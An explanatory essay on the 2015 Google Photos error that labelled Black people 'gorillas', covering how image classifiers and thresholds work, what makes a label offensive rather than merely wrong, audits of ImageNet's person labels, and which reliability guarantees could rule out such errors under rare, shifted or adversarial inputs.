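# Whether a classifier can be guaranteed never to make an offensive prediction, and what blocking labels costs

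## The 2015 Google Photos error and how an image classifier makes one

An image classifier is a trained program that scores how well each label in a fixed list, such as "dog" or "birthday party", fits a picture. Photo apps use classifiers to sort and search pictures that their owners never labelled. Engineers train a classifier by running thousands of example pictures through it and adjusting it until its labels mostly match the right ones, instead of writing rules for telling a dog from a horse. Because it is trained this way, the classifier can label pictures the engineers never saw, but they cannot look up beforehand what it will do with a particular one.

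In June 2015, a month after Google Photos launched, its classifier labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas". Google apologised, tried to fix the error, and then stopped the app from applying that label to any picture. Blocking an output means stopping a product from showing it, whatever the input.

### What Alciné found and what Google did

On the evening of June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, noticed that Google had sorted his photos into named folders. Most of the names were right. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* listed "airplanes", "skyscrapers", "bikes" and "cars" among them, along with a set of graduation pictures. One folder was named "gorillas". According to Metz (2021), *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, it held more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of a friend nearly a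 year earlier at a concert in Prospect Park.

Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "My friend's not a gorilla." He added that the app was doing this only to his photos with her, and asked what sample images Google could have collected to get such a result. Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, replied within an hour and a half, according to The New York Times (2015).

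*Google Photos Has This Embarrasing Facial Recognition Error* (James W, 2015) reproduces tweets in which Zunger asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, announced a fix that would take a few hours to reach everyone, and asked Alciné the next morning to check it. The fix had not fully worked. In Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Alciné reported that two photos still came up under "gorilla" and "gorillas". Zunger later wrote that the app should no longer be making "piles" with that label and that searches were mostly fixed, though they could still return photos in which the software had failed to detect a face.

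Judging by that exception, Google had probably repaired search by withholding "gorilla" results wherever the app's face detector found a face. If so, this was a conditional block, which stops an output only when a stated condition holds, and it failed on exactly the photos where the detector missed a face.

Google's first fix was not effective, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), so the company decided to stop applying the "gorilla" tag to any photo. The New York Times described the removal at the time as temporary and as covering nearly everything to do with gorillas, including the ability to search for them. For the longer term, Zunger promised work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. In 2018, a Google spokesperson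 confirmed to Wired that "gorilla" was still censored.

### How a photo tagger works

Google published a fairly full account of an earlier version of its tagger in *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013). That version made photos searchable on Google+, the company's social network at the time. The 2015 app may have differed in its details, but any such tagger needs the same parts.

An image classifier starts with a list of labels, fixed before training, and can answer only from that list. Rosenberg's team drew up about 2,000 classes from the most popular labels on Google+ Photos, keeping those that a person could recognise by eye. Each class was an entity with its own code, which kept "jaguar" the animal separate from "Jaguar" the car maker.

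The team then took training images from the web, each with its correct label. It used 5,000 per class, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet, the leading public competition in image recognition. Rosenberg noted that web images did not look much like the photos people keep on their phones. A web picture of a flower is often a careful close-up, while a personal photo may have the flower somewhere in a cluttered frame. The tagger therefore had a distribution shift by design, meaning that the inputs it received in use differed from those used to train and test it. The team found that the tagger still worked well.

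The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, the network computes a score for every label. A training procedure then compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the correct label would score a little higher next time and the others a little lower. After enough passes over enough images, the network scores most pictures sensibly.

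What the finished network does with a photo $x$ can be written in two lines. Most of the chain turns the pixels into a list of numbers $h(x)$, which summarises shapes, textures and colours. In a common design, the last step computes for each label $k$

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers fixed in training. The first formula adds up the evidence for the label, and the second squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Geometrically, every photo is a point in a space of many dimensions, and each label has a single flat plane through that space with "gorilla" on one side, say, and "not gorilla" on the other. Rosenberg was surprised that one plane could do as well as it did on a class like "car", which has to take in both the outside of a car and the view from the driver's seat.

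The product shows a label only if its score reaches a set threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from the company's course for beginners, explains thresholds with a spam filter. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam email in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, because some spam no longer scores high enough to be caught.

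Blocking the gorilla label, as Google did, is the extreme case of raising its threshold. Scores never go above 1, so if the threshold for "gorilla" is 1.1, no photo can get the label. This eliminates all false positives and all true positives.

The last part is the test set, the labelled photos that engineers keep out of training and use to measure how often the classifier is right. One common measure is precision, the share of photos given a label for which that label is correct. On its test set, Rosenberg's team saw double the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. The team also used precision to cut its list of 2,000 classes to the best 1,100 for launch. So Google was already leaving out labels in 2013 because the classifier was not accurate enough on them.

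### One photo, from pixels to a wrong label

One of the concert pictures is a close shot of a dark-skinned woman outdoors. Google published no scores for it, so the figures here are invented. The network reduces the photo to its list of numbers and computes a total for each label: 0.4 for "concert", 0.9 for "person" and 1.9 for "gorilla". The second formula turns these totals into scores of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.87. With a threshold of 0.8 for every label, the app shows only "gorilla". The error occurs because the photo's point is on the wrong side of a plane, not because the program crashed or the code contains a typo.

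An engineer could raise the threshold for "gorilla" to 0.9, which would remove the label from this photo. But a second photo from the same evening, with a total of 2.5, scores 0.92 and would keep the label. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would fix that photo too, but it would also remove the correct label from every zoo photo of a gorilla that scores below 0.95. The engineer still can't know whether another misclassified photo, in a different user's account, scores 0.97.

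Testing might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the test set holds 20,000 photos, 50 of them of gorillas, and the app labels 46 photos "gorilla", 45 of them correctly. Precision is 98 percent, which makes "gorilla" look like one of the app's best labels. Precision would be the same whether the one mislabeled photo showed a dark boulder or a Black woman at a concert. If the test set contained no photo much like Alciné's, the figure would not reflect that kind of error at all.

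Metz wrote that Alciné might have let a single mistake go, but the folder held more than 80 photos. Photos of the same person on the same occasion sit close together in the network's space, so when one falls on the wrong side of a plane, many of the others probably do too. A classifier with a low average error rate can therefore have a very high error rate for one person.

Most errors of this kind are harmless. The 2013 tagger mistook a goat for a dog and a banana slug for a snake. Rosenberg saw it as a strength that the system confused things that look alike, since these mistakes were "the type that a person might make". The 2015 app mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and filed a picture of a skateboarder's bloody elbow under "food", as The New York Times reported. Zunger considered the gorilla label the same kind of error. PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags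 Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015) quoted him calling it "ordinary machine learning trouble", though he granted that the history of racism made this instance particularly bad.

### The disputed cause

Why did the point land on the wrong side? People who worked at Google have given two different answers.

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported an explanation from two former employees who had worked on the technology. They said Google had not put enough photos of Black people in the training images, and had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. Their account of the training images fits what Google had written about its earlier tagger, which learned from web images. DIYPhotography's *African Americans Tagged As “Gorillas” By Google Photos App* reported that, at the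 time of the incident, the AI expert Vivienne Ming blamed the preponderance of white people in such images.

Zunger gave the other answer in his 2017 Medium essay "Asking the Right Questions About AI". He had been the technical leader of Google's social products, including photos. He wrote that the training data did include a wide range of people of all races, unlike the data for an HP webcam that had trouble with Black faces because its makers had trained it only on white faces. One of the causes he named was that photography's standards for a good image still favour white faces. During the incident, FOX61 reported, he had similarly told Twitter users that image recognition struggled with obscured faces and with different skin tones and lighting, and that Google "used to have a problem with people (of all races) being tagged as dogs".

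Independent evidence supports parts of this explanation. In later marketing for its Pixel phones, Google wrote that stray light does more damage to pictures of people with darker skin, often leaving their faces in complete shadow, and that such pictures tend to be blurrier in low light. These are marketing statements about cameras, but they describe a real way the error can happen, because a photo with less detail in the face gives the network less information for telling a person from an ape. James W, a Nairobi technology writer who tried the app's face-grouping feature in its first weeks, found that it worked very well on Caucasian faces but produced many mismatches on African ones, especially darker faces or faces in low light. Flickr's tagger, built by another company, had labeled both a Black man and a white woman "ape" a month before the Google Photos error, and a shortage of Black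 faces in training does not explain the mistake about the white woman.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because "a wide range" and "not enough" can both be true of the same collection. Neither side gave counts. The distribution of the photos within the training data also matters. Metz describes Clarifai, a New York start-up that was training a filter to recognise pornography in 2017. It used images from pornography sites for the pornographic class and bought stock photos for the harmless class. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so the system was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. Clarifai's data included many Black people, but mostly in the pornographic class. Similarly, a collection could contain many well-lit portraits of Black people and still give a network little help in classifying a dim, close-up snapshot.

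The employees' account of the training data is probably right but incomplete. They spoke anonymously, but they had less reason than Zunger to defend the product, and Google's later actions support their account. A spokesman told The New York Times in 2023 that the company had improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets". Zunger's account gives a reason to doubt that more photos would have fully fixed the problem.

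Testing the app on more employees' photos might not have caught the error. African Americans made up 2 percent of Google's workforce at the time, according to USA Today, so a random sample of 20 employees had about a two in three chance of including no Black testers, and a sample of 100 still had about a 13 percent chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). Even a Black tester could have missed the error. Alciné is Black and had enough photos to fill a row of folders, but by his own account the error appeared only in the photos he had with one friend. If he had been a tester and had never gone to that concert, he might well have reported that the app worked.

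That autumn, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, said that teaching a machine to avoid such mistakes would take thousands or millions of examples covering all the types of error. A company that uses these systems has to "deal with the fact that there will be mistakes", he said in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Google dealt with this one by removing the label. The remaining questions are whether anyone can rule out such an error in advance without removing the label, and how removing it affects the product and who is worse off as a result.

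## What makes a prediction offensive and not merely wrong

Google Photos labeled clocks as hubcaps and a Black woman as a gorilla. Both labels were false, so in terms of accuracy they are the same kind of error. Ruling out the second error in advance, without promising a classifier that never errs, requires saying how it differs from the first.

### The pair as the unit

A prediction is offensive, and not merely wrong, when the label and the input together demean someone, though each may be harmless alone. "Gorilla" is the right label for a zoo picture of a gorilla, and Alciné's concert photos were ordinary snapshots. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about the Google case, where the tag and the image became a problem only when the app put them together.

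This can be written with sets. Let $X$ be all the photos anyone could feed to the app and $L$ its list of labels. Every prediction the app could make is a pair $(x, k)$, with $x$ from $X$ and $k$ from $L$. Let $T$ be the pairs in which the label is true of the photo, and $F$ the forbidden pairs, those that demean someone. If $S(x)$ is the set of labels the app shows for photo $x$, a false label is a $k$ in $S(x)$ with $(x,k)$ outside $T$. An offensive prediction is a $k$ in $S(x)$ with $(x,k)$ inside $F$. A guarantee that the app never makes one is the statement

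$$(x,k) \notin F \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } k \in S(x).$$

Accuracy is about $T$ and the guarantee is about $F$. The two sets overlap in every possible way:

| | Harmless | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **True label** | "gorilla" on a zoo photo of a gorilla | a racial slur on a photo of someone from the group it refers to |
| **False label** | "hubcap" on a photo of a clock | "gorilla" on a photo of a Black woman |

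A classifier with no false labels could therefore still make offensive predictions if its list contained a slur. Engineers also know much less about $F$ than about $T$. They have a large sample of $T$ because people labelled the training and test photos, but usually nobody has recorded which labels would be insulting for those photos.

### Four kinds of harm

Katzman and colleagues give the most useful account of what might put a pair into $F$. They study representational harm, which occurs when a system's output lowers the standing of a social group. They contrast it with allocational harm, which occurs when people in a group unfairly lose access to things like jobs, loans or housing. They distinguish four types of representational harm in image tagging.

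- **Reifying** a group means treating it as natural and fixed when its boundaries are contested. A program that sorts faces into two genders does this.
- **Stereotyping** means repeating an over-general belief about a group, as when a tagger puts "nurse" on pictures of female doctors.
- **Demeaning** means suggesting that a group's members deserve less respect. Racial epithets do this on any photo. "Gorilla" does it on a photo of Black people, because of the long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas.
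- **Erasing** means failing to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity. A tagger erases Muslims if it leaves "person" off photos of people in hijabs, and it erases Judaism if its list has labels for Christian artefacts but none for a menorah.

Researchers still use the scheme. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) repeats the four types for image tagging and gives the tag "animal" on a photo of a Black person as its example of demeaning.

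A set of forbidden pairs can guard against only part of the harm that taggers do. It captures demeaning labels well, and also stereotyping of the "nurse" sort, but it can't capture erasure, where the fault is a label that the app doesn't show. An app that showed no labels would satisfy the guarantee and still fail to recognise anyone. Forbidden pairs also miss some demeaning behaviour. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a tagger that applies "beautiful" less often to one racial group than to others. No single use of "beautiful" is offensive, so no pair belongs in $F$, and the insult appears only when someone compares the rates.

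Offence can be defined by what a system does or by what happens to people afterwards. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, complain that earlier work used "harm" for both. Writing about programs that generate text, they treat demeaning as a type of behaviour and the harm as its effects. In their account, the output reinforces a social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, and may also hurt or influence people later. The terms are still not settled, and *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) observes that Corvi and colleagues appear to define an erasing act without defining erasure. A guarantee needs a definition based on behaviour, because an engineer can check which label an app attaches to a photo but not how every viewer will take it. Someone therefore has to judge the likely effect beforehand and record that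 judgement in $F$.

### The argument from history

Could a classifier learn $F$ by itself, given enough photos? On the discussion forum LessWrong, *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* blamed the 2015 error on a training set with too few Black people in it, and called adding more "the good solution". A commenter, Gwern, replied that this misses what made the error offensive. With a few steps filled in that Gwern left implicit, the argument runs:

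1. An image classifier learns only from pictures and the labels attached to them.
2. Training for accuracy penalises a false label for being false, whatever the label means to people.
3. Humans look rather like other great apes, so a program that confuses them is making an ordinary visual mistake.
4. This particular mistake is offensive because of the history of racism. Without that history it might have been benign.
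5. The labelled pictures do not contain that history.
6. So training for accuracy gives the classifier no reason to avoid this mistake more than any other.

A common penalty for giving the score $p$ to a label that doesn't apply is $-\ln(1-p)$, which depends only on the score. If the network scores a photo of a woman 0.87 for "gorilla", the penalty is 2.04. If it scores the photo 0.87 for "seal", the penalty is also 2.04, so training corrects both errors equally strongly.

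Equal penalties are only the default, however. An engineer could multiply the penalty by 100 whenever "gorilla" scores highly on a photo of a person, and the classifier would then learn to avoid that mistake, even if it made more mistakes of other kinds. But the engineer would be applying their own knowledge of the history behind one label, and any offensive labels they didn't think of would keep the default penalty. The argument therefore holds in a slightly weaker form, which is that knowledge of which mistakes are offensive has to come from somewhere other than correctly labelled photos.

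It is also not quite true that training pictures contain no history. People on the web chose those pictures and wrote the words around them, and some of those people were racists. A Google representative conceded something close to this after a later labelling failure. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the company answered that an accurate model may learn or even amplify existing biases in its data. This doesn't rescue the idea that accuracy training could learn to avoid offence, and probably makes things worse, since nothing in the data marks a racist association as one to avoid. A classifier rewarded for matching its data will tend to reproduce it. (Programs that learn from large amounts of text are a different case, because text does describe the history of racism. The argument applies to taggers like the 2015 one.)

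Additional photos would still help. If better data cuts all confusions between people and animals by a factor of 100, it cuts the offensive ones too, and Black users would notice the difference. But if the argument is right, offensive mistakes would not disappear sooner than harmless ones. Gwern suggested forbidding labels such as "ape" and "gorilla" unless the score for "human" is very low, which is a conditional block that a person adds from outside the classifier.

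### Dogs, seals and what they are evidence of

Gwern's evidence for the argument was that the same system had classified white people as "dogs" and "seals", which no journalists had bothered to report. If so, the classifier was confusing people of several races with animals, and history made one of those mistakes an outrage.

The part about journalists is wrong. On June 30, 2015, while Google was still working on the fix, Zunger tweeted that until recently the software "was confusing white faces with dogs and seals". Colorlines' *ICYMI* printed the tweet. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database also quoted it and added that African Americans were not the only group the app had mislabelled.

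Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted Zunger's claim that white people had been labelled as seals, because Zunger had led the team responsible and published no pictures or counts. For every thousand Black people labelled as gorillas, there might have been a thousand white people labelled as seals, or only one. The commenter also found it odd that no user had shared a screenshot of a seal label, since people like to share funny machine errors, and that Google's publicists hadn't used such cases to soften the story. The commenter thought the seal errors had most likely occurred only on distorted or blurry photos or in an internal version. Gwern replied that Alciné wasn't disinterested either, and that the press routinely leaves out such context.

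The doubter has the better case on how often this happened. All the reports trace back to Zunger, and his "until recently" could easily refer to an internal version, since the app had been public for only about a month. His remark can't show that the classifier failed white and Black users at similar rates. But the argument from history doesn't depend on similar rates, only on the premise that "seal" on a photo of a white man is a smaller insult than "gorilla" on a photo of a Black man. Most people would grant that premise even if no app had ever made the seal mistake.

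### Hard cases

The label "dog" is a less clear case than "seal". In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), William Damien described searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman. He had edited the picture in black and white to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt, and suspected that this had confused the software. Damien compared the result to the gorilla case and wrote that both mistakes carried "a double, derogatory meaning". On his account, "dog" belongs in $F$ for at least some photos, even though it sounds like a harmless slip when Zunger mentions it. But "dog" is correct when a man is holding his dog. Whether the pair is forbidden therefore depends on who and what else is in the picture, and some viewers will disagree.

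Katzman and colleagues give a subtler case, the tag "costume" on a photo of a religious group's wedding clothes. They count it as demeaning because it trivialises the group's traditions. Such an error could arise when a model trained on photos of North American weddings has to recognise Indian ones, a situation Google's Jeff Dean described in American Scientist's *First Person*. It is unclear whether the label is even false, because "costume" can mean either fancy dress or the traditional dress of a people. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford have written of "traditional Bahamian costumes" with no apparent disrespect. A tagger may keep separate internal codes for the two senses, but the user sees only the word and has to infer which is meant. The definition still covers this case, because it depends only on whether the pair demeans someone. However, it doesn't help a tester who has never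 thought of "costume" as a potentially offensive word.

A label can also be true and still do harm. Some taggers tend to describe men by profession and women by appearance, and Katzman and colleagues consider this harmful even when every tag is correct. As with "beautiful", most of the harm comes from the pattern. A single true label can demean by itself, and the clearest examples are outdated words for groups of people. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford put ImageNet Roulette online, a program that let people upload photos of themselves and see how a classifier would label them. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, quotes a Black user who got only four labels whichever photo he tried: "Black", "Black African", "Negroid" and "Negro". He pointed out that the possible labels also included "Doctor" and "Parent".

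All four labels identify his race correctly. "Negro" was a standard, polite word in American English in the 1950s and is now offensive to many people, so the pair is now in $F$ even though the photo, the label and its literal truth haven't changed. Strictly, $F$ needs to be defined for a particular date, because a classifier that satisfied the guarantee at release can violate it years later even if the program hasn't changed.

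### Writing the list down

If the classifier can't learn $F$ from its photos, people have to write it down. Katzman and colleagues call the matching way of testing a tagger incidence-based measurement. The tester draws up a list of problematic tags, kinds of image or pairings, runs the tagger on a collection of photos, and checks whether anything on the list occurs. (Their other approaches compare tag rates or accuracy between groups, alter a photo to see whether its tags change, or inspect the network's internals. A comparison of rates is what would expose the "beautiful" problem.)

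Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta published such a list in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). They marked 18 animal labels and the label "prison" from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, as harmful on photos of people. The animals include the apes, several monkeys, "swine", "slug", "snake" and "rat". "Dog" counts as harmful only in a set of face-only photos. In a set of everyday scenes, they recorded it separately as possibly legitimate, because people in such scenes often hold pets. The list is sensible, but it omits "seal" and "costume", so a tagger could avoid every label on it and still put "costume" on a wedding photo. Goyal and colleagues warn that their tests are not comprehensive.

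Katzman and colleagues think that identifying every problematic pairing beforehand is "likely impossible", and that even a partial list takes extensive background knowledge. The main obstacle is that nobody has a list of the kinds of photo a label could be paired with. "A wedding" is an obvious kind, but only somebody who has seen the insult, or who knows the tradition well enough to foresee it, would list "a wedding in clothes that outsiders might take for fancy dress". If such a list existed, the number of pairs would be manageable. Google's 2013 tagger launched with 1,100 labels. Pairing each of them with 1,000 kinds of photo gives 1.1 million combinations, and at ten seconds each, one person could judge them all in about a year and a half of full-time work. ImageNet's creators organised far more labour than that, with over 50,000 online workers checking over 160 million candidate images.

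"Likely impossible" is an unproven judgement, and there is a partial workaround. A tester can forbid a broad class of pairs without listing them, such as any animal label on any photo that contains a person. A broad rule catches unlisted examples, but only of a kind of insult that somebody has already thought of. This one covers "seal" and would have covered Damien's grandmother, but it misses "costume" and also forbids the correct label on the photo of the man with his dog.

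### The audit of ImageNet's person labels

The largest published attempt to sort labels by offensiveness used labels from ImageNet. The full collection has about 14 million images under nearly 22,000 labels, of which 2,832 describe people. The labels come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that Princeton researchers began in 1985. The ImageNet team dropped any label whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur" when it built the collection in 2009, but many insults remained.

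In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students from four countries sort the person labels. The students marked a label "offensive" if it was inherently so, like a racial slur or profanity, "sensitive" if it could cause offence when applied inappropriately, and "safe" otherwise. Yang and colleagues gave them "Asian", "Christian", "Woman" and "thief" as examples of sensitive labels, and told them to choose one of the two unsafe marks when in doubt. Online workers separately rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each safe label brings a picture to mind, and Yang and colleagues recommended training only on labels that scored 4 or more. They reported the unsafe labels as one total, which Ruiz breaks down.

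| Verdict | Number of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive in any context | 438 | racial and sexual slurs |
| Sensitive, depending on context | 1,155 | "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | "policyholder" |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | "gymnast" |
| **All person labels** | **2,832** | |

An offensive label is forbidden with every photo, and a sensitive one only with some. Sensitive labels outnumber offensive ones by more than two and a half to one, so for most of the 1,593 unsafe labels, whether a prediction was offensive depended on the photo. Yang and colleagues decided to remove all of these labels, along with 600,040 images. The exact counts deserve little weight, because they depend on 12 people and on an instruction to err on the side of caution. Yang and colleagues called offensiveness subjective and "constantly evolving", and planned to let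 users report further labels.

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, object that the audit never defines safety, so it is unclear for whom the remaining labels are safe. This seems only partly fair, since the students' instructions explain the categories with examples. A more serious limitation is that the students judged words without photos. They rated "rapper" safe and easy to picture, yet 66 percent of the images that Yang and colleagues sampled for it showed someone with dark skin, compared with an average of 6 percent across the labels they checked. A classifier that learns from those images may well label a photo of a Black accountant "rapper", which would stereotype the person even though the label was rated safe.

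The audit has also had little influence on classifiers. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 publicly available models trained on the full ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 were made after its release.

Even universal adoption would not have prevented the 2015 error, because the students reviewed only the labels that describe people, and ImageNet lists "gorilla" under animals. Yang and colleagues noted that people also appear in pictures of pets, household objects and sports. They left those parts of the collection for later work and expected the problem to be smaller there.

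## What "never" and "unforeseen" can mean

With a complete list of forbidden pairs, Google could have made at least five different promises about its tagger in 2015. All five sound like "it won't insult anyone", but Google could have kept most of them and still labelled Alciné's friend a gorilla.

### Five claims about one photo

Let $W$ be the set of photos on which the app shows a false label, and $B$ the set on which it shows an offensive one. A photo $x$ is in $B$ whenever $(x,k)$ is a forbidden pair for some label $k$ in $S(x)$. Let $D$ be the usual source, the mix of photos that testers sample from. The running example is one of Alciné's concert photos, which was in both $W$ and $B$.

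The most familiar claim is that average error is low:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in W] \le 0.02$$

A photo picked at random from the usual source has at most a 2 percent chance of getting a false label. That limit covers all false labels, offensive or not, so the concert photo could still be mislabeled.

Low error in every named group is a stronger claim. It sets a limit for each group $g$ separately, where $D_g$ is the part of the usual source that belongs to the group:

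$$\Pr_{x \sim D_g}[x \in W] \le 0.02 \quad \text{for every named group } g$$

Accuracy in the worst group can be far below the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrities. It was right on 94.8 percent of test photos overall, but on only 41.1 percent in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and sex. When they instead trained it to reduce the worst group's error, and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3 percent and average accuracy fell to 91.8 percent. A group claim would have ruled out a tagger that failed most Black users, but not the error on the concert photo, which could be among the 2 percent of errors in its group. The claim also covers only the groups someone has listed. If the list has "Black people" but not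 "Black people in dim light, close up", error in the unlisted group can be far above 2 percent.

A third claim puts a bound on the probability of an offensive label:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B] \le 10^{-6}$$

A failure rate of one in a million does not amount to never in a large photo collection. By 2025 Google Photos held over 9 trillion photos and videos, according to Google, and that rate across all of them would mean more than 9 million failures. A rate of one in a billion would still mean more than 9,000, and the concert photo could be one of them. Testing on a finite sample of the usual inputs also cannot bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on up to a million variants of school mathematics problems, and for a model with no observed failures it gives a range of 0 to 0.00053 percent.

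The fourth claim drops probability and covers every photo in some stated set $A$:

$$x \notin B \quad \text{for every } x \in A$$

Whether the claim rules out the error on the concert photo depends on $A$. If $A$ consists of the test photos and all barely visible alterations of them, the concert photo is almost certainly outside it. If $A$ is "all photos with a person in them", the concert photo is inside, and the claim rules the error out. In the first case, the distance around a test photo within which the claim is proved is called a certified radius.

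*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest built on a claim of this kind. A classifier must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer, and $A$ is every image that all the human judges agree is plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle. Attackers get the classifier's full code and may submit any image. A classifier fails if it gives a single confident wrong answer, and wins the prize if it goes 90 days without one. Winning would be good evidence for the claim but not proof, because a failing image might exist that nobody found.

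The strongest claim covers every input:

$$x \notin B \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The concert photo is in $X$, so this claim rules out that error too. $X$ also contains every other possible grid of coloured pixels, most of which look like static. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. On a panel summarised in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot argued that without some check on inputs, researchers will never produce a model that responds correctly to all possible inputs. Avoiding insults is easier than being correct, though, because a wrong label, such as "curtain" for static, can be inoffensive.

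Only the stated-set and every-input claims justify the word "never". Researchers use "guaranteed" more loosely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept either a proof that a system meets its specification on all inputs, relative to a model of the world, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes both under "guaranteed safety". A company could therefore call its tagger guaranteed in an accepted technical sense while still expecting it to produce labels that insult some users.

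### Three ways an input can be unforeseen

An unforeseen input is a kind of input that no tester tried before release. It may be rare, it may come from a source that has changed, or somebody may have chosen it to make the classifier fail.

Rare inputs are the mildest case. Test sets contain far fewer inputs than a model receives in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed language models process each day. So some kinds of input will first appear after release, even if the source doesn't change. All five claims stay true when that happens, because the source always contained those inputs, but this may not help the people affected. If dim close-ups of dark-skinned people at concerts make up one photo in ten million, a tagger can fail on every one of them and still satisfy a one-in-a-million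 bound.

A change in the source of the photos is worse. When the app launches in a new country, for example, or phones get a night mode, the photos no longer come from $D$. The average and probability claims were about $D$, so they can now be false. The probability of failure rises at most tenfold if no kind of photo becomes more than ten times as common as before, but there is no such limit if a wholly new kind of photo appears.

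The group claim survives one sort of change. Let $e_g$ be the error in group $g$ and $q_g$ the group's new share of the photos. When only the shares change, and the groups cover all the photos, the new average error is

$$\sum_g q_g e_g \le \max_g e_g$$

If the app is wrong on 1 percent of daylight photos and 2 percent of night photos, its error on any mix of the two is at most 2 percent. This is why Sagawa and colleagues train for the worst group. This limit no longer holds when the photos within a group change. In an experiment on income data in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a classifier trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 55 percent after a change of environment, and 8 percent in the worst group. Training for the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to only 56 percent.

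Could engineers at least notice that a claim has stopped being true? Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound for two-way classifiers, such as one that answers "gorilla" or "not gorilla":

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + d + \lambda$$

Engineers can measure the old error $e_{\text{old}}$. The term $d$ is the most that the classifier's rate of disagreement with any one rival classifier can rise from the old photos to the new, and engineers can estimate it from unlabelled photos alone. They generally can't estimate $\lambda$ without labelled photos from the new source. This term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family under study could reach on the two sources, and it can be large when similar photos have different right answers in each. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict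 Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) similarly concludes that estimating accuracy on a new source is impossible without assumptions about how the source has changed.

This matters more for offence than for ordinary error. When "Negro" went from polite to insulting, the right answer changed for the same photos, so a monitor that checked only the incoming photos would not have detected the change. Stavropoulos works on programs that must either produce a classifier with bounded error on the new source or report a shift, but the error bound still includes $\lambda$.

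Finally, somebody may be looking for a failure, such as a prankster or a journalist checking whether Google has fixed the app. This person doesn't sample from $D$. If they can find even one photo in $B$, they can submit it a thousand times and get a thousand failures, so the average, group and probability claims don't limit how many failures they can cause. The stated-set claim still holds, but only for photos in the set.

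How far an attacker can go varies. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe five grades of freedom:

- a change to a given input that no human could detect
- any change that keeps the content, so that a picture of a particular person still shows that person
- any input that looks real
- any input with the required content, such as some cat or other
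- any input whatever

The relevant grade for a photo app is probably "any photo that clearly shows a person". Users can upload anything, which is the last grade, but a screenshot of an offensive label embarrasses the company only if viewers can see a person in the photo. Proofs about undetectable changes cover far fewer photos than the relevant grade does.

Some engineers treat accidents and attacks as separate problems. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), an international safety standard that covers automated driving, has one procedure for known scenarios and another for the residual risk from unknown ones. It leaves out cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse.

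| Claim | Rare, from the usual source | From a changed source | Chosen to cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average error | True, but allows the failure | May be false | May be false |
| Low error in every named group | True, but allows the failure | True if only the groups' shares change | May be false |
| Failure probability below a bound | True, but allows the failure | May be false | May be false |
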